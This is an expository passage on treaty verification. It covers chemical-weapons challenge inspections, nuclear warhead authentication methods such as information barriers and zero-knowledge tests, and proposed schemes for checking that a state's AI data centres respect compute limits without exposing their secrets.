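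An observer is still useful because the requesting state is more likely to believe a result if its own representative watched the inspectors at work. The observer can also privately pass the inspectors intelligence about where to look, so a certifier that excluded B's observer would need another way to receive B's leads. The treaty already lets the inspected state decide how much of the site the observer sees. It may also refuse the observer altogether, though the report will record the refusal. But if it accepts the observer, it cannot stop the inspectors from sharing their findings. An agreement on AI could let B's observer follow the procedure, such as how the inspectors chose which rooms to enter, while requiring the inspectors to keep their findings to themselves until the agreed conclusion was ready.

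### What practice inspections exposed

By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held trial challenge inspections, some of them with OPCW staff. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop what the British had learned at their own government sites. One lesson was that a host that prepares carefully can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive. He also advised hosts to admit when they didn't know an answer, and not to be too helpful, because inspectors who felt they were being led became suspicious.

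A government that thinks its secrets rule out any inspection should take Walker's first lesson seriously. However, the British trials focused on protecting sensitive information, so they are better evidence that a host can keep its secrets than that inspectors would catch a state determined to cheat.

The exercises also exposed practical weaknesses. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard. Some of the worst briefings were at American military sites, where they tended to be as uninformative as possible. The trials used teams of about ten people, although a large site might need several times as many. Time was also short. The OPCW estimated that inspectors could realistically collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site in 84 hours, and that they would need to take them at least two days before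 the end of that period.

Tucker's imaginary inspection combined many of these difficulties. Thirty inspectors went to a chemical complex with about 50 structures. The hosts made them wait the full 108 hours and sent nearly all the workers home, supposedly to make the visit easier, after which nobody could find some of the keys. They refused to let the inspectors sample drums of what looked like chemical waste and offered them water from the treatment plant instead. The inspectors eventually got some access to every structure and found no banned chemical, but they still had unanswered questions. The host government declared the request frivolous and demanded damages. The scenario shows how a state could follow the timetable and still leave inspectors with unanswered questions, though it doesn't show how often this would happen, because the organisers invented the events.

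Tucker's experts were sceptical about managed access in general. They thought that it serves the inspected state and offers inspectors few benefits, and that inspectors become suspicious when a host asks for too much of it. An honest state that covers everything it is entitled to cover may therefore receive a worse report than one that covers only what it must.

### Why no state has asked for one

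The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) reported that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, and no request has become public since that report. Before the treaty took effect, some people had expected three or four a year.

States have suspected violations without requesting inspections. In 2003 the United States publicly accused Iran of stockpiling chemical weapons. Iran denied it, and the United States never requested an inspection. In April 2018 an American-led coalition bombed Syria over chemical weapons, again without requesting one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), an article in an American law journal, argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. The coalition's decision to attack without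 using the available procedure is a discouraging precedent for anyone hoping that inspections will prevent attacks.

Asada suggests four reasons for the American reluctance. An inspection that found nothing might seem to clear a guilty state and make action against it harder. The accused state might retaliate by requesting an inspection in the United States, and a president who used the 1998 law to refuse would put the country in breach of the convention. The request might reveal what American intelligence knew and how it had found out. The United States might also have wanted to protect its wider relations with the accused state.

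The OPCW's own explanation is that threats have changed and that members have asked for other kinds of mission. Its staff have investigated the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Britain and Germany under special arrangements. The OPCW's explanation fits poisonings well, because the main questions are what the substance was and who used it, and there may be no obvious building to search. It does not explain the case of Iran, which was suspected of having a secret stockpile, because the procedure was meant for such suspicions. Asada's reasons fit that case better, though he infers them from public statements and circumstances, without a record of what officials discussed.

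Disuse has also made the procedure harder to use. By 2002, according to Tucker's experts, challenge inspections could no longer be called a normal part of the treaty, and the first one was sure to draw intense press attention. They thought one or two a year would be healthy. Britain has argued that regular use would strengthen deterrence, while India has objected that entering somebody else's house should not become a casual habit. Many members have also neglected practical arrangements. In May 2025, 51 had still not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies for them to use. These gaps probably result from disuse more than they cause it, but they could badly delay an inspection whose deadlines are measured in hours.

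States do use a milder procedure in Article IX, under which one member formally asks another to explain itself. Dozens did this in October 2021 over the 2020 poisoning of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within two days with a 235-page document and a set of questions for its accusers (Meier and Kelle, 2021). The exchange showed that the two sides disagreed on the basic facts (Arms Control Association, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). In February 2026 five European governments told the OPCW that they had found a lethal toxin, epibatidine, in samples from Navalny's body. They sent Russia a request for clarification in March, and Russia responded eight days later. France sent a follow-up letter in May, which the OPCW passed to its members in *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). None of these steps puts an inspector inside a building,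 and they warn the suspected state, which can use the time to remove evidence.

### Access without an accusation

Part of the trouble is that a challenge inspection begins with one government accusing another. The OPCW cannot start one itself. Discussing alleged chemical attacks in Sudan in March 2026, its Director-General told members that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative". Britain foresaw the problem in 1989 and proposed an additional type of inspection that would involve no allegation of a breach. Developing countries rejected the proposal because it looked too much like a challenge inspection and would have brought more inspectors to their factories.

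The nuclear system has something close to what Britain wanted. The Additional Protocol, which supplements a state's basic safeguards agreement, dates from 1997 and followed the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. It gives IAEA inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond those they visit routinely. The IAEA decides when to ask, often to clear up a question or inconsistency in a state's declarations, and Asada notes that it need not suspect a violation. It normally gives 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours when inspectors are already at the site. At places the state has not declared, the IAEA may ask only to take environmental samples. A state that cannot allow this must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at nearby locations or by other means.

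Article 7 of the Protocol provides for managed access. A state may ask for special arrangements to prevent the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. It can tell the IAEA which places might need them in advance, in its declarations. The arrangements must not stop inspectors from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

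The chemical rule, Part X, lets a state protect its national security in general but requires it to make an effort in return. The nuclear rule, Article 7, allows fewer reasons for restricting access, with no general exception for national security, and inspectors must still be able to reach a conclusion, however hard the state has tried. State A would prefer the chemical rule because it could cite its military software as a reason for covering equipment. State B would get more from the nuclear rule, under which A could cover the equipment only if the inspectors could still answer B's question.

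## Instruments that show the answer and hide the measurement

Inspectors looking for chemical weapons don't need to see inside a radar set, so a host can cover it without hindering the inspection. In nuclear disarmament, the object inspectors need to examine is itself secret. Suppose a state has agreed to dismantle 100 warheads and presents 100 sealed containers. Some might hold fakes, while the real warheads sit in a hidden reserve. A good detector could identify plutonium from the gamma rays and neutrons that pass through a container's wall. But a physicist could also use detailed readings to work out what the warhead contains and how its parts fit together.

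A rival might use what the readings reveal to improve its defences, and another country might use it to build a bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to help others acquire nuclear weapons, so even a willing state could not lawfully give the readings to an international inspector.

American and Russian negotiators avoided the problem by limiting missiles, bombers and submarines, which inspectors can count. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of leaks has kept direct checks on warheads out of practical use for more than fifty years. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no state has yet tried to prove to a treaty partner that it has dismantled a warhead. The evidence about the instruments described here therefore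 comes from laboratories and exercises.

### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and displays only an agreed result. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a fairly simple one that Britain and Norway built. A germanium detector next to a sealed container records the energies of the gamma rays coming out. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the pattern identifies the material. A program in a closed electronic unit compares the pattern with the one expected from the declared material, then turns on a green light if enough of that material is present and a red light if not. The unit immediately deletes the readings.

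The barrier also depends on rules for the people involved. When the two countries tested theirs, the host's staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched, and the host read the inspectors' notes before letting them leave.

The program can test an item in two ways. With the attribute method, the two sides agree on a few properties that a warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and the program checks each one against a published threshold. With the template method, the program compares the item with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

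*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes the weaknesses of both the attribute and template methods. Once the sides have fixed the thresholds for attributes, the host knows which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed. If the threshold was 2 kilograms of plutonium and a component held 4, the host could remove almost half the plutonium and still get a green light. A template would expose the missing metal and could also distinguish one type of warhead from another, but it requires a reference warhead, which the inspectors cannot open either. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking the reference warhead from a randomly chosen missile during a surprise visit, because a country that relies on its missiles for deterrence will have put real warheads on them. Governments have mostly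 preferred attributes so far, partly because that method needs no secret object for comparison.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the attribute method from 1996 to 2002. Both countries had more weapons plutonium than they needed and were considering placing some of it under permanent IAEA monitoring. Converting it into forms that revealed no secrets could have taken decades, so they wanted the IAEA to be able to check it before then, even as intact warhead components. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's side of the project, explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that the partners considered every available measurement method and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

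*Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) lists the three yes-or-no questions the partners settled on: whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeds a threshold set for that site. The prototype, AVNG, was a large box that enclosed the container. A gamma-ray detector handled the first two questions. For the third, a neutron counter estimated the mass from neutrons that arrived in bursts, since a single fission releases several at once. A watchdog circuit shut the system down if anyone opened the box. The partners also planned to supply the IAEA with plutonium samples intended to pass or fail each test, so that inspectors could see that both lights worked.

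The United States, Russia and the IAEA never settled how the IAEA could be sure that the box displayed the correct result. The inspected state had to build the equipment on its own territory, and its security officials had to approve it. Bringing in equipment from outside would not have solved the problem. As Mayhew describes, American or Russian officials would have examined an IAEA instrument by methods they would not disclose. If they approved it, the IAEA would have had to check that they had not altered it. If they rejected it, they might have kept it without giving a reason. The partners eventually agreed that all three should design, build and test the equipment together, but in 2002 the two governments declared the project complete before anyone had done so. They had not agreed on who would pay, or on when plutonium would count as permanently removed from weapons use.

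American and Russian laboratories kept developing AVNG and by 2010 had demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. This is good evidence that a nuclear-armed state can accept such a device as safe for its secrets, but little evidence that inspectors could trust the lights, because the IAEA never authenticated the prototype. Mayhew thinks the partners would probably have solved the remaining problems with more time. Shea was similarly optimistic at a seminar that a Vienna research centre summarised in *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), but still listed authentication as unresolved twelve years after the project ended.

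### The UK-Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began their project in 2007, the first in which a nuclear-armed state worked on this problem with a state that had no nuclear weapons. Britain could not share any weapon data with Norway, so the two countries swapped roles in the first exercises. Norway played the nuclear-armed "Torland", Britain played the inspectors, and a mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. Each country built a prototype instrument from a joint design, and both prototypes worked in a June 2009 exercise. The players didn't have to authenticate the equipment that the host supplied, which was the problem the Trilateral partners had failed to solve.

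The later version measured real plutonium. It checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold, because a state might regard the exact ratio in its warheads as secret. The team tested it in 2012 on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. They then changed the analysis to improve its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples. They also wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in low-level code closer to what the processor runs, to see which was easier to check for tampering.

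Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still describes the device as a research tool. One difficulty is that an inspector, unlike a laboratory testing known samples, has to interpret a light without knowing what is in the container. This was harder still in a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, where the hosts would not say how they had built the containers or share plans of the building, so the Norwegian inspectors could not work out how someone might fool the detector. A green light means that the right radiation reached the detector, but the inspectors still need to know that it came from the right object.

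### The zero-knowledge warhead test

An information barrier collects secret data that must then be protected. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid collecting the secret data at all. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

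In their earlier paper, Glaser and colleagues illustrate the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold equal numbers of marbles, without revealing how many. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles, and finds that every pair matches, so he can be fairly confident about the tenth. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If Bob counts the same total in both, the bags held equal numbers, but he can't tell how many of the marbles in each bucket came from the bag.

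In the warhead test, the buckets are glass tubes of gel full of tiny liquid droplets. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet may expand into a bubble large enough to see. The bubbles remain, so a tube adds up all its exposures. The host places an item between a neutron source and a row of tubes, and the pattern of bubbles forms a rough X-ray-like picture. Before the inspection, the host secretly "preloads" the tubes with the negative of that picture, so that the two cancel out. With three tubes and an agreed total of 1,000, the invented numbers might look like this:

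| | Tube 1 | Tube 2 | Tube 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret preload | 700 | 300 | 500 |
| Bubbles added through a genuine warhead | 300 | 700 | 500 |
| Total the inspector sees | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bubbles added through a fake | 300 | 850 | 500 |
| Total the inspector sees | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

A genuine warhead gives the same count that an empty stand would have produced, which the inspector could have predicted without visiting. Real counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the total, or 32 bubbles here. This scatter also reveals nothing about the warhead, because it depends only on the total. The fake's extra 150 bubbles are nearly five times the usual scatter, so they stand out.

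A cheating host could preload the tubes with the negative of the fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare a set of tubes for every item, including the reference warhead, and the inspector decides at the last minute which set goes with which item. With one reference warhead and one fake, the host has a 50 per cent chance of a match by luck in each round. After five rounds, the chance of escaping detection is about 3 per cent if the inspector notices every mismatch.

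With *n* items, one of them the reference, the host's best plan is to make all the others fakes and preload for them. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate that its chance of escaping one round is at most

1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*)

Here 1/*n* is the chance that the one honest set of tubes is paired with the reference warhead, and *β* is the chance that a mismatch passes unnoticed. With ten items and *β* at 10 per cent, a cheating host goes undetected 19 per cent of the time, and further rounds reduce this.

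### What the experiments found

Philippe and colleagues tested the idea at Princeton with blocks of aluminium and steel under a metal hood. They used seven detectors and added up ten exposures to reach a total of about 1,200 bubbles in each. For every arrangement, they calculated how often a genuine item would produce deviations at least as large by chance:

| Object under the hood | Probability of such deviations from a genuine item |
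|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 47 per cent |
| Left and right swapped | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel block added | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel block removed | About 3 in 10^16 |
| One steel block replaced with aluminium | 1.3 per cent |

The test easily caught the first three fakes, but the result for the last was borderline. It would have passed if the two sides had agreed on a 1 per cent cutoff. A 5 per cent cutoff would have caught it, but would also have rejected one genuine item in 20. More bubbles or more rounds would help. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, presented at Los Alamos, Glaser and Goldston (2015) describe a computer simulation in which the method could detect the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, 7 per cent of the total, from a test object. The laboratory experiment used no nuclear material and viewed its objects from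 one angle, so it is better evidence for the principle than for how the method would perform on a warhead.

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear weapons work for the American government, identify several practical problems with the proposal. They point out that matching items might all be empty containers, so at least one has to be a warhead that the inspectors already trust. That warhead must be available at every test and guarded between tests. Computers can repeat a test quickly, but each warhead measurement could take tens of minutes or even hours.

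Their most serious objection is that a failed test can reveal secrets. If the neutron source did not switch on, for example, the inspector would see the whole preload, which is a negative of the warhead. A slight misalignment would leave faint outlines, and an inspector who kept the results of many tests might combine them into something useful. Before trusting the equipment, inspectors would also want to see it reject a fake, and that rejection would expose part of the preload.

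Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the tubes on film, leaving the film undeveloped, and letting the host check the tubes before the inspector does. If the host found nothing revealing, it would release the tubes, and the inspector would develop the film to check that nobody had altered them. This protects the host from accidental disclosure, but it also lets the host withhold embarrassing results. Marleau and colleagues warn that withholding results would cancel some of the benefit of the inspector's free choice. They propose pooling the bubbles from all the tubes to remove information about position, though they are unsure whether the remaining numbers would be harmless.

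They also point out that a zero-knowledge proof in cryptography convinces only the person who made the random choices, since the two participants could have staged the exchange. In arms control, both sides usually want others to believe the result too. If a neutral certifier ran such a test on State A, State B would have to trust that the certifier had chosen at random and had not let A know the choice in advance.

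### Two suspicious parties and one machine

Both kinds of instrument face the problem that stalled the Trilateral partners. The inspected state fears that the device will leak secrets, perhaps through a hidden memory or transmitter, and its check for leaks is called certification. The inspectors check for tampering, which is called authentication, because the device could be rigged to show a green light whenever the host sends a secret signal. Each side would like to examine the device last and alone, but only one can. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes certification as a prime opportunity for the host to tamper, because the inspectors may not be present.

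Designing an instrument jointly removes some of the suspicion about it. If both sides have agreed on every part and every line of code, neither has to work out what the other's machine is meant to do. The British and Norwegian teams found that joint design helped. But agreeing on a design doesn't prove that the device in use matches it. Testing the device on samples gives only partial assurance, since a rigged device could work correctly until it received a signal to cheat.

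Another remedy is to make several identical units and choose among them at random. In the British-Norwegian design, the inspectors can ask the host to swap any module for a spare and take the original away to examine. Kowitt and colleagues describe a version in which the inspectors supply *n* copies of an instrument. The host takes all but two of them apart, and the sides use the last two interchangeably. If the inspectors had rigged two copies, the chance that exactly those two survived would be

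2 ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)]

or about 2 per cent with ten copies. That figure applies only if the trick needs both surviving copies. A spy might need just one leaking unit, and a single rigged copy among ten would survive 20 per cent of the time. Getting that down to 2 per cent would take 100 copies. The host must also be able to recognise a rigged unit when it takes one apart, and the inspectors have to keep the last two in sight.

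Random choice works less well after a measurement, when the device may still hold secrets. Britain and Norway were willing to let inspectors examine every module after use except the data-processing module, which a cheating host would have the most reason to alter.

The third remedy is to build something simple enough to check completely. A modern processor has millions of components too small for X-rays to show individually. One proposal is to use 1980s computers, whose larger parts are easier to examine. Kowitt and colleagues built an information barrier with no digital processor or software, using about 500 ordinary parts such as resistors and transistors. The raw signal passes through only 15 of these parts. Inspectors could X-ray each part or cut samples open. The approach would be hard to copy in an AI data centre, where the evidence is digital.

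The device works because each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies. Faster neutrons reach the detector sooner, so a circuit can select an energy by counting only during a set interval. This one counts neutrons that arrive 54 to 58 millionths of a second after each pulse, which uranium-235 absorbs strongly, and separately counts those that arrive after 95 to 105 millionths, which the uranium in the test does not. The more uranium-235 in the beam, the lower the ratio of the first count to the second. To stop inspectors from calculating the amount in the warhead from this ratio, the host adds a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness to both the reference and the item under test. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) had already shown experimentally that physical masking of this kind was feasible.

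In the test, highly enriched uranium stood in for a genuine warhead and gave a ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008. Depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, stood in for a fake and gave 0.482 ± 0.016. The gap is about six times the combined uncertainty, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison was easy because the two materials differ so much. The team has not yet tried the device on plutonium or on fakes with the right material in the wrong shape. The neutron source was also unsteady, and the main result uses only the two days when it was stable.

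Even in a simple instrument, someone could substitute a part at the factory or during shipping, and the team has not worked out how to authenticate the detector, the power supply, the cables or the neutron source. A rigged detector could feed false pulses into a circuit that works correctly. The two sides would have to negotiate how to check the parts, including where each one came from and how many to destroy in testing. Chinese scientists might contribute ideas, since researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published a zero-knowledge scheme for checking warheads in 2025.

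## Checking an AI data centre without copying what is in it

An inspector can test a warhead once and leave, but an AI program produces new evidence all the time, and anyone who reads digital evidence can copy it. State A claims that from January to March nobody used the chips at its twelve declared data centres to train a model with more than 10^24 operations. To check this, a certifier must account for three months of work by 120,000 chips without copying A's models, its customers' data or its military software.

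Several groups have designed ways to do this that share a basic plan. A keeps a full record of what its chips did and gives the certifier only digital fingerprints of it. The certifier later picks pieces of the record at random, and a closed set of computers repeats the work they describe to check whether the record is true. Engineers have tested some parts of the procedure, but nobody has yet run the whole thing.

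### From the chips to the verdict

The certifier's inspectors first count the chips and compare them with A's declaration. They also check that data can leave only through declared network links, and they seal the server cabinets. Cankaya's 2026 MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, treats seals as only one layer of protection because a government's specialists might defeat them. Its design relies mainly on cameras, guards and repeated spot checks. AI chips also break down often, and Harack and colleagues note that an inspector might have to watch every repair.

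Once the chips are running, A makes a cryptographic commitment to a record of their work, which fixes the record's contents without revealing them. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of characters. The same data always gives the same string, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can practically work back from the string to the data. The certifier stores the strings, while A stores the data and a log of which job each string belongs to.

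A training run is a long series of small adjustments to a model's parameters. If A saves and fingerprints the parameters at intervals, it divides the run into segments. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol of this kind, in which each segment depends only on the saved states at its two ends, so an auditor can rerun one segment without the others. Because the saved states also link the segments, the certifier can follow a run back to its beginning, even if that was before January, and add up its operations.

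When the quarter is over, the certifier picks segments at random. A has already committed to its records, so it cannot alter only the ones the certifier will examine. For each chosen segment, A sends the starting parameters, training data, code and settings to the closed computers. These check the data against the fingerprints, repeat the calculation, and compare the result with the one A recorded.

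In Cankaya's design, the computers release only the fingerprints they checked if they find nothing wrong, and point to the suspicious ones if they do. The certifier can reduce this to a single sentence for State B, saying whether the claim held. A check can also go wrong in three ways, and Cankaya treats each differently:

- If A cannot produce the data, or the data does not match its fingerprint, A has failed.
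- If the rerun gives a different result, A may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so someone has to investigate.
- If the closed computers disagree with one another, they release nothing, and that also leads to an investigation.

### How many segments to rerun

Suppose that each piece of A's record covers one chip working for one hour. Over 90 days, A's chips produce 259 million such pieces. At the slower of the two speeds assumed earlier, a forbidden run takes about 694,000 chip-hours, or 0.27 per cent of the total. To hide the run, A has to describe those hours falsely. If a share *p* of the pieces is false and the certifier reruns *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false piece is

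1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 0.27 per cent, this gives:

| Pieces rerun | Chance of catching the forbidden run |
|---|---|
| 100 | 24 per cent |
| 300 | 55 per cent |
| 1,000 | 93 per cent |
| 1,700 | 99 per cent |

To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run, the certifier would need to rerun about 1,120 pieces, which eight chips could do in six days. This assumes that A cannot predict which pieces will be chosen, that the rerun exposes every false piece it examines, and that a single chip-hour can be rerun alone. If the rerun exposed only half of the false pieces it examined, the certifier would need about 2,240. At the faster speed, a forbidden run takes fewer chip-hours and is harder to find, so the number would be about 2,800.

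The third assumption is the least realistic, because thousands of chips work together on each step of a large training run. If the smallest piece that could be rerun were one minute of work by 10,000 chips, the certifier would need about 187,000 chip-hours. That would take 1,000 chips about eight days, but it is still less than a thousandth of the computing A's own chips did in the quarter.

Cankaya points out that the number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false, not on the size of the program. But a treaty limit is a fixed amount of computation, so in a program ten times as large, the same forbidden run would account for a tenth as large a share of the records, and the certifier would need ten times as many checks. That would probably still be feasible.

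False alarms could be a bigger problem. If one in a thousand honestly reported pieces failed its rerun, an honest A would have at least one failure in about two-thirds of its audits.

### Why an honest rerun may not match

Reruns of AI work often give slightly different results because computers round their numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds each small addition away and gets 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips do enormous numbers of additions, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once.

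One response is to accept small differences. The protocol in *Trusting What You Cannot See* requires fingerprints to match exactly but allows recalculated numbers to differ within a margin that depends on the number format. However, a cheat could hide information in the small differences that any margin allows. A margin also makes disputes more likely when several computers repeat the same work.

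Cankaya would instead have A record everything that affects the rounding, so that the closed computers can add the numbers in the original order. While a model answers requests, the only such detail that keeps changing is how many it handles together, which A can log as a single number. Cankaya has shown exact reruns for a model with 4 billion parameters, using a program that was not built for speed. This is encouraging, but A's claim is about training, and a large training run is much harder to reproduce.

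Matching results are not conclusive either, because A might fabricate records of work it never did that still pass a partial rerun. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists tests for such forgeries among the problems that still need research.

Some mismatches will remain unexplained. The checks won't deter cheating if A can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, and the agreement will soon collapse if B treats every one as cheating. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on an investigation that always ends by finding either an error or bad faith, though that would be hard to guarantee. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps, from a request for clarification through closer inspection to a temporary shutdown of the chips concerned.

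### Confidential computing

Both sides need evidence that the closed computers run the agreed program and leak nothing. Confidential computing is meant to provide this, and some leading AI chips already include it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Before sending any data, each side checks that the signature is genuine and that the software is the program it approved. The chip also encrypts what it holds in memory, so the computer's owner cannot read it.

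A's own chips could use the same features to sign a certificate for every job they ran. A would then have to prove that it had not thrown any certificates away. Baker and colleagues think A might be able to do this if the chips would start only with approved software that wrote a certificate for every job. They also say it remains difficult to identify models and data that an operator has disguised.

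Companies developed confidential computing to protect customers from the firm that runs their computers, not to withstand a major power. According to Trask and colleagues, the technology's guarantees fail if that firm and the chip's manufacturer work together against the user. A cloud customer may reasonably think this unlikely, but B has much less reason to, since A's government could put pressure on both companies.

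The security record is also mixed. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Harack and colleagues reply that only the computers doing the checking strictly need confidential computing, and both sides could guard those closely. Network equipment could record the work of A's other chips. If A used both methods, a cheat would have to defeat two separate systems. Cankaya prefers that the system's security not depend on any chip that both sides must trust.

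### The OpenMined demonstrations

The first practical test of confidential computing on an AI chip by two organisations took place in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the test with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public language model, in place of one of its secret models. The British institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of a secret test. Each also provided a fake version in the same format, so a researcher could write the test program without seeing the original. Both organisations read and approved the program. An H100 chip on Microsoft's cloud then received the model and the data in encrypted form, ran the test, sent the result to the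 researcher who had proposed it, and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The researcher learned the result without direct access to the model's parameters or the test data, but could see the model's design, which a company would normally want to hide. Since the model and the data were both public, the test protected no real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the test therefore missed the central milestone.

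Google DeepMind and its partners reached that milestone in August 2026, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with one set of questions from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, and another from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which wanted to know whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore. The evaluators could not see the model's secret parameters, and Google could not see the questions or the model's answers. Each side could also hide parts of its code, as long as those parts used only approved operations that could not send data out.

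The 2026 pilot is good evidence that organisations with real secrets can agree to such a test, but much weaker evidence about rival governments. The partners all wanted the pilot to succeed, and it ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust that Google and the chipmakers would not collude. It also covered only one model. A's claim depends on what all of its chips did for three months, and testing a model cannot establish that.

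### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Deutsche Börse uses 60 tapping and recording devices to monitor trading traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. In one of A's data centres, taps would fingerprint all traffic between a group of AI chips and the outside world, and the certifier would receive only the fingerprints.

As with a warhead detector, neither side would trust a tap built by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that does not need a processor both sides trust, and Cankaya builds on the idea.

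In Cankaya's version, the certifier's tap sends out its fingerprints as light in an optical fibre. A glass splitter gives A a copy, and A recalculates the fingerprints to check that the tap has sent nothing else. Because the tap might hide a message in the timing or colour of the light, A's equipment receives the signal and retransmits it. Another splitter returns a copy of this new signal to the certifier's device, which checks that A has not altered the contents. Each side trusts its own processor, and they need to agree only on simple parts such as splitters, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

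Cankaya wants the whole system to add less than 10 per cent to the cost of the chips it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Companies already sell taps and splitters, but nobody has built the hardwired filter that a treaty would need to strip hidden messages from the traffic. Engineers at Amodo are still testing whether splitters work at the fastest link speeds.

Large training runs are harder to check. A model answering requests can run on a few hundred chips that exchange little data with the outside world, so taps at the edge of that group are enough. A large training run may spread over a whole data centre, so the certifier would have to treat the entire cluster as one group or tap the much faster links inside it.

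### Where the rerun takes place

Harack and colleagues propose doing the checking in a neutral data centre, run by a third country or an international institution and monitored by both rivals. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. A would bring the data behind the fingerprints, B could bring its own secret tests, and the computers would delete everything afterwards. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines if somebody attacked the building.

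Some questions might need human judgement. Harack and colleagues suggest that a person could examine selected data and give one yes-or-no answer per question. These assessors would remember what they saw, so they might have to accept limits on their later employment or, in extreme cases, live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think would usually be unworkable.

Work on a neutral data centre could start immediately, but there is no publicly known way to secure one against the most capable governments. Cutting it off from outside networks would protect A's data but make the building harder for the two sides to monitor. Harack and colleagues think that whether anyone can build such a place is crucial to the future of AI verification.

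Cankaya would rather put the closed computers in a room inside A's data centre, so that A's secrets never leave the site even in encrypted form. The room might need as few as three racks of equipment. A, B and a third party would each supply a set of computers from a different source, and all three sets would have to produce the same answer before anything left the room. But twelve data centres might need twelve such rooms, secrets could leak from any of them, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. A rigged computer could also leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

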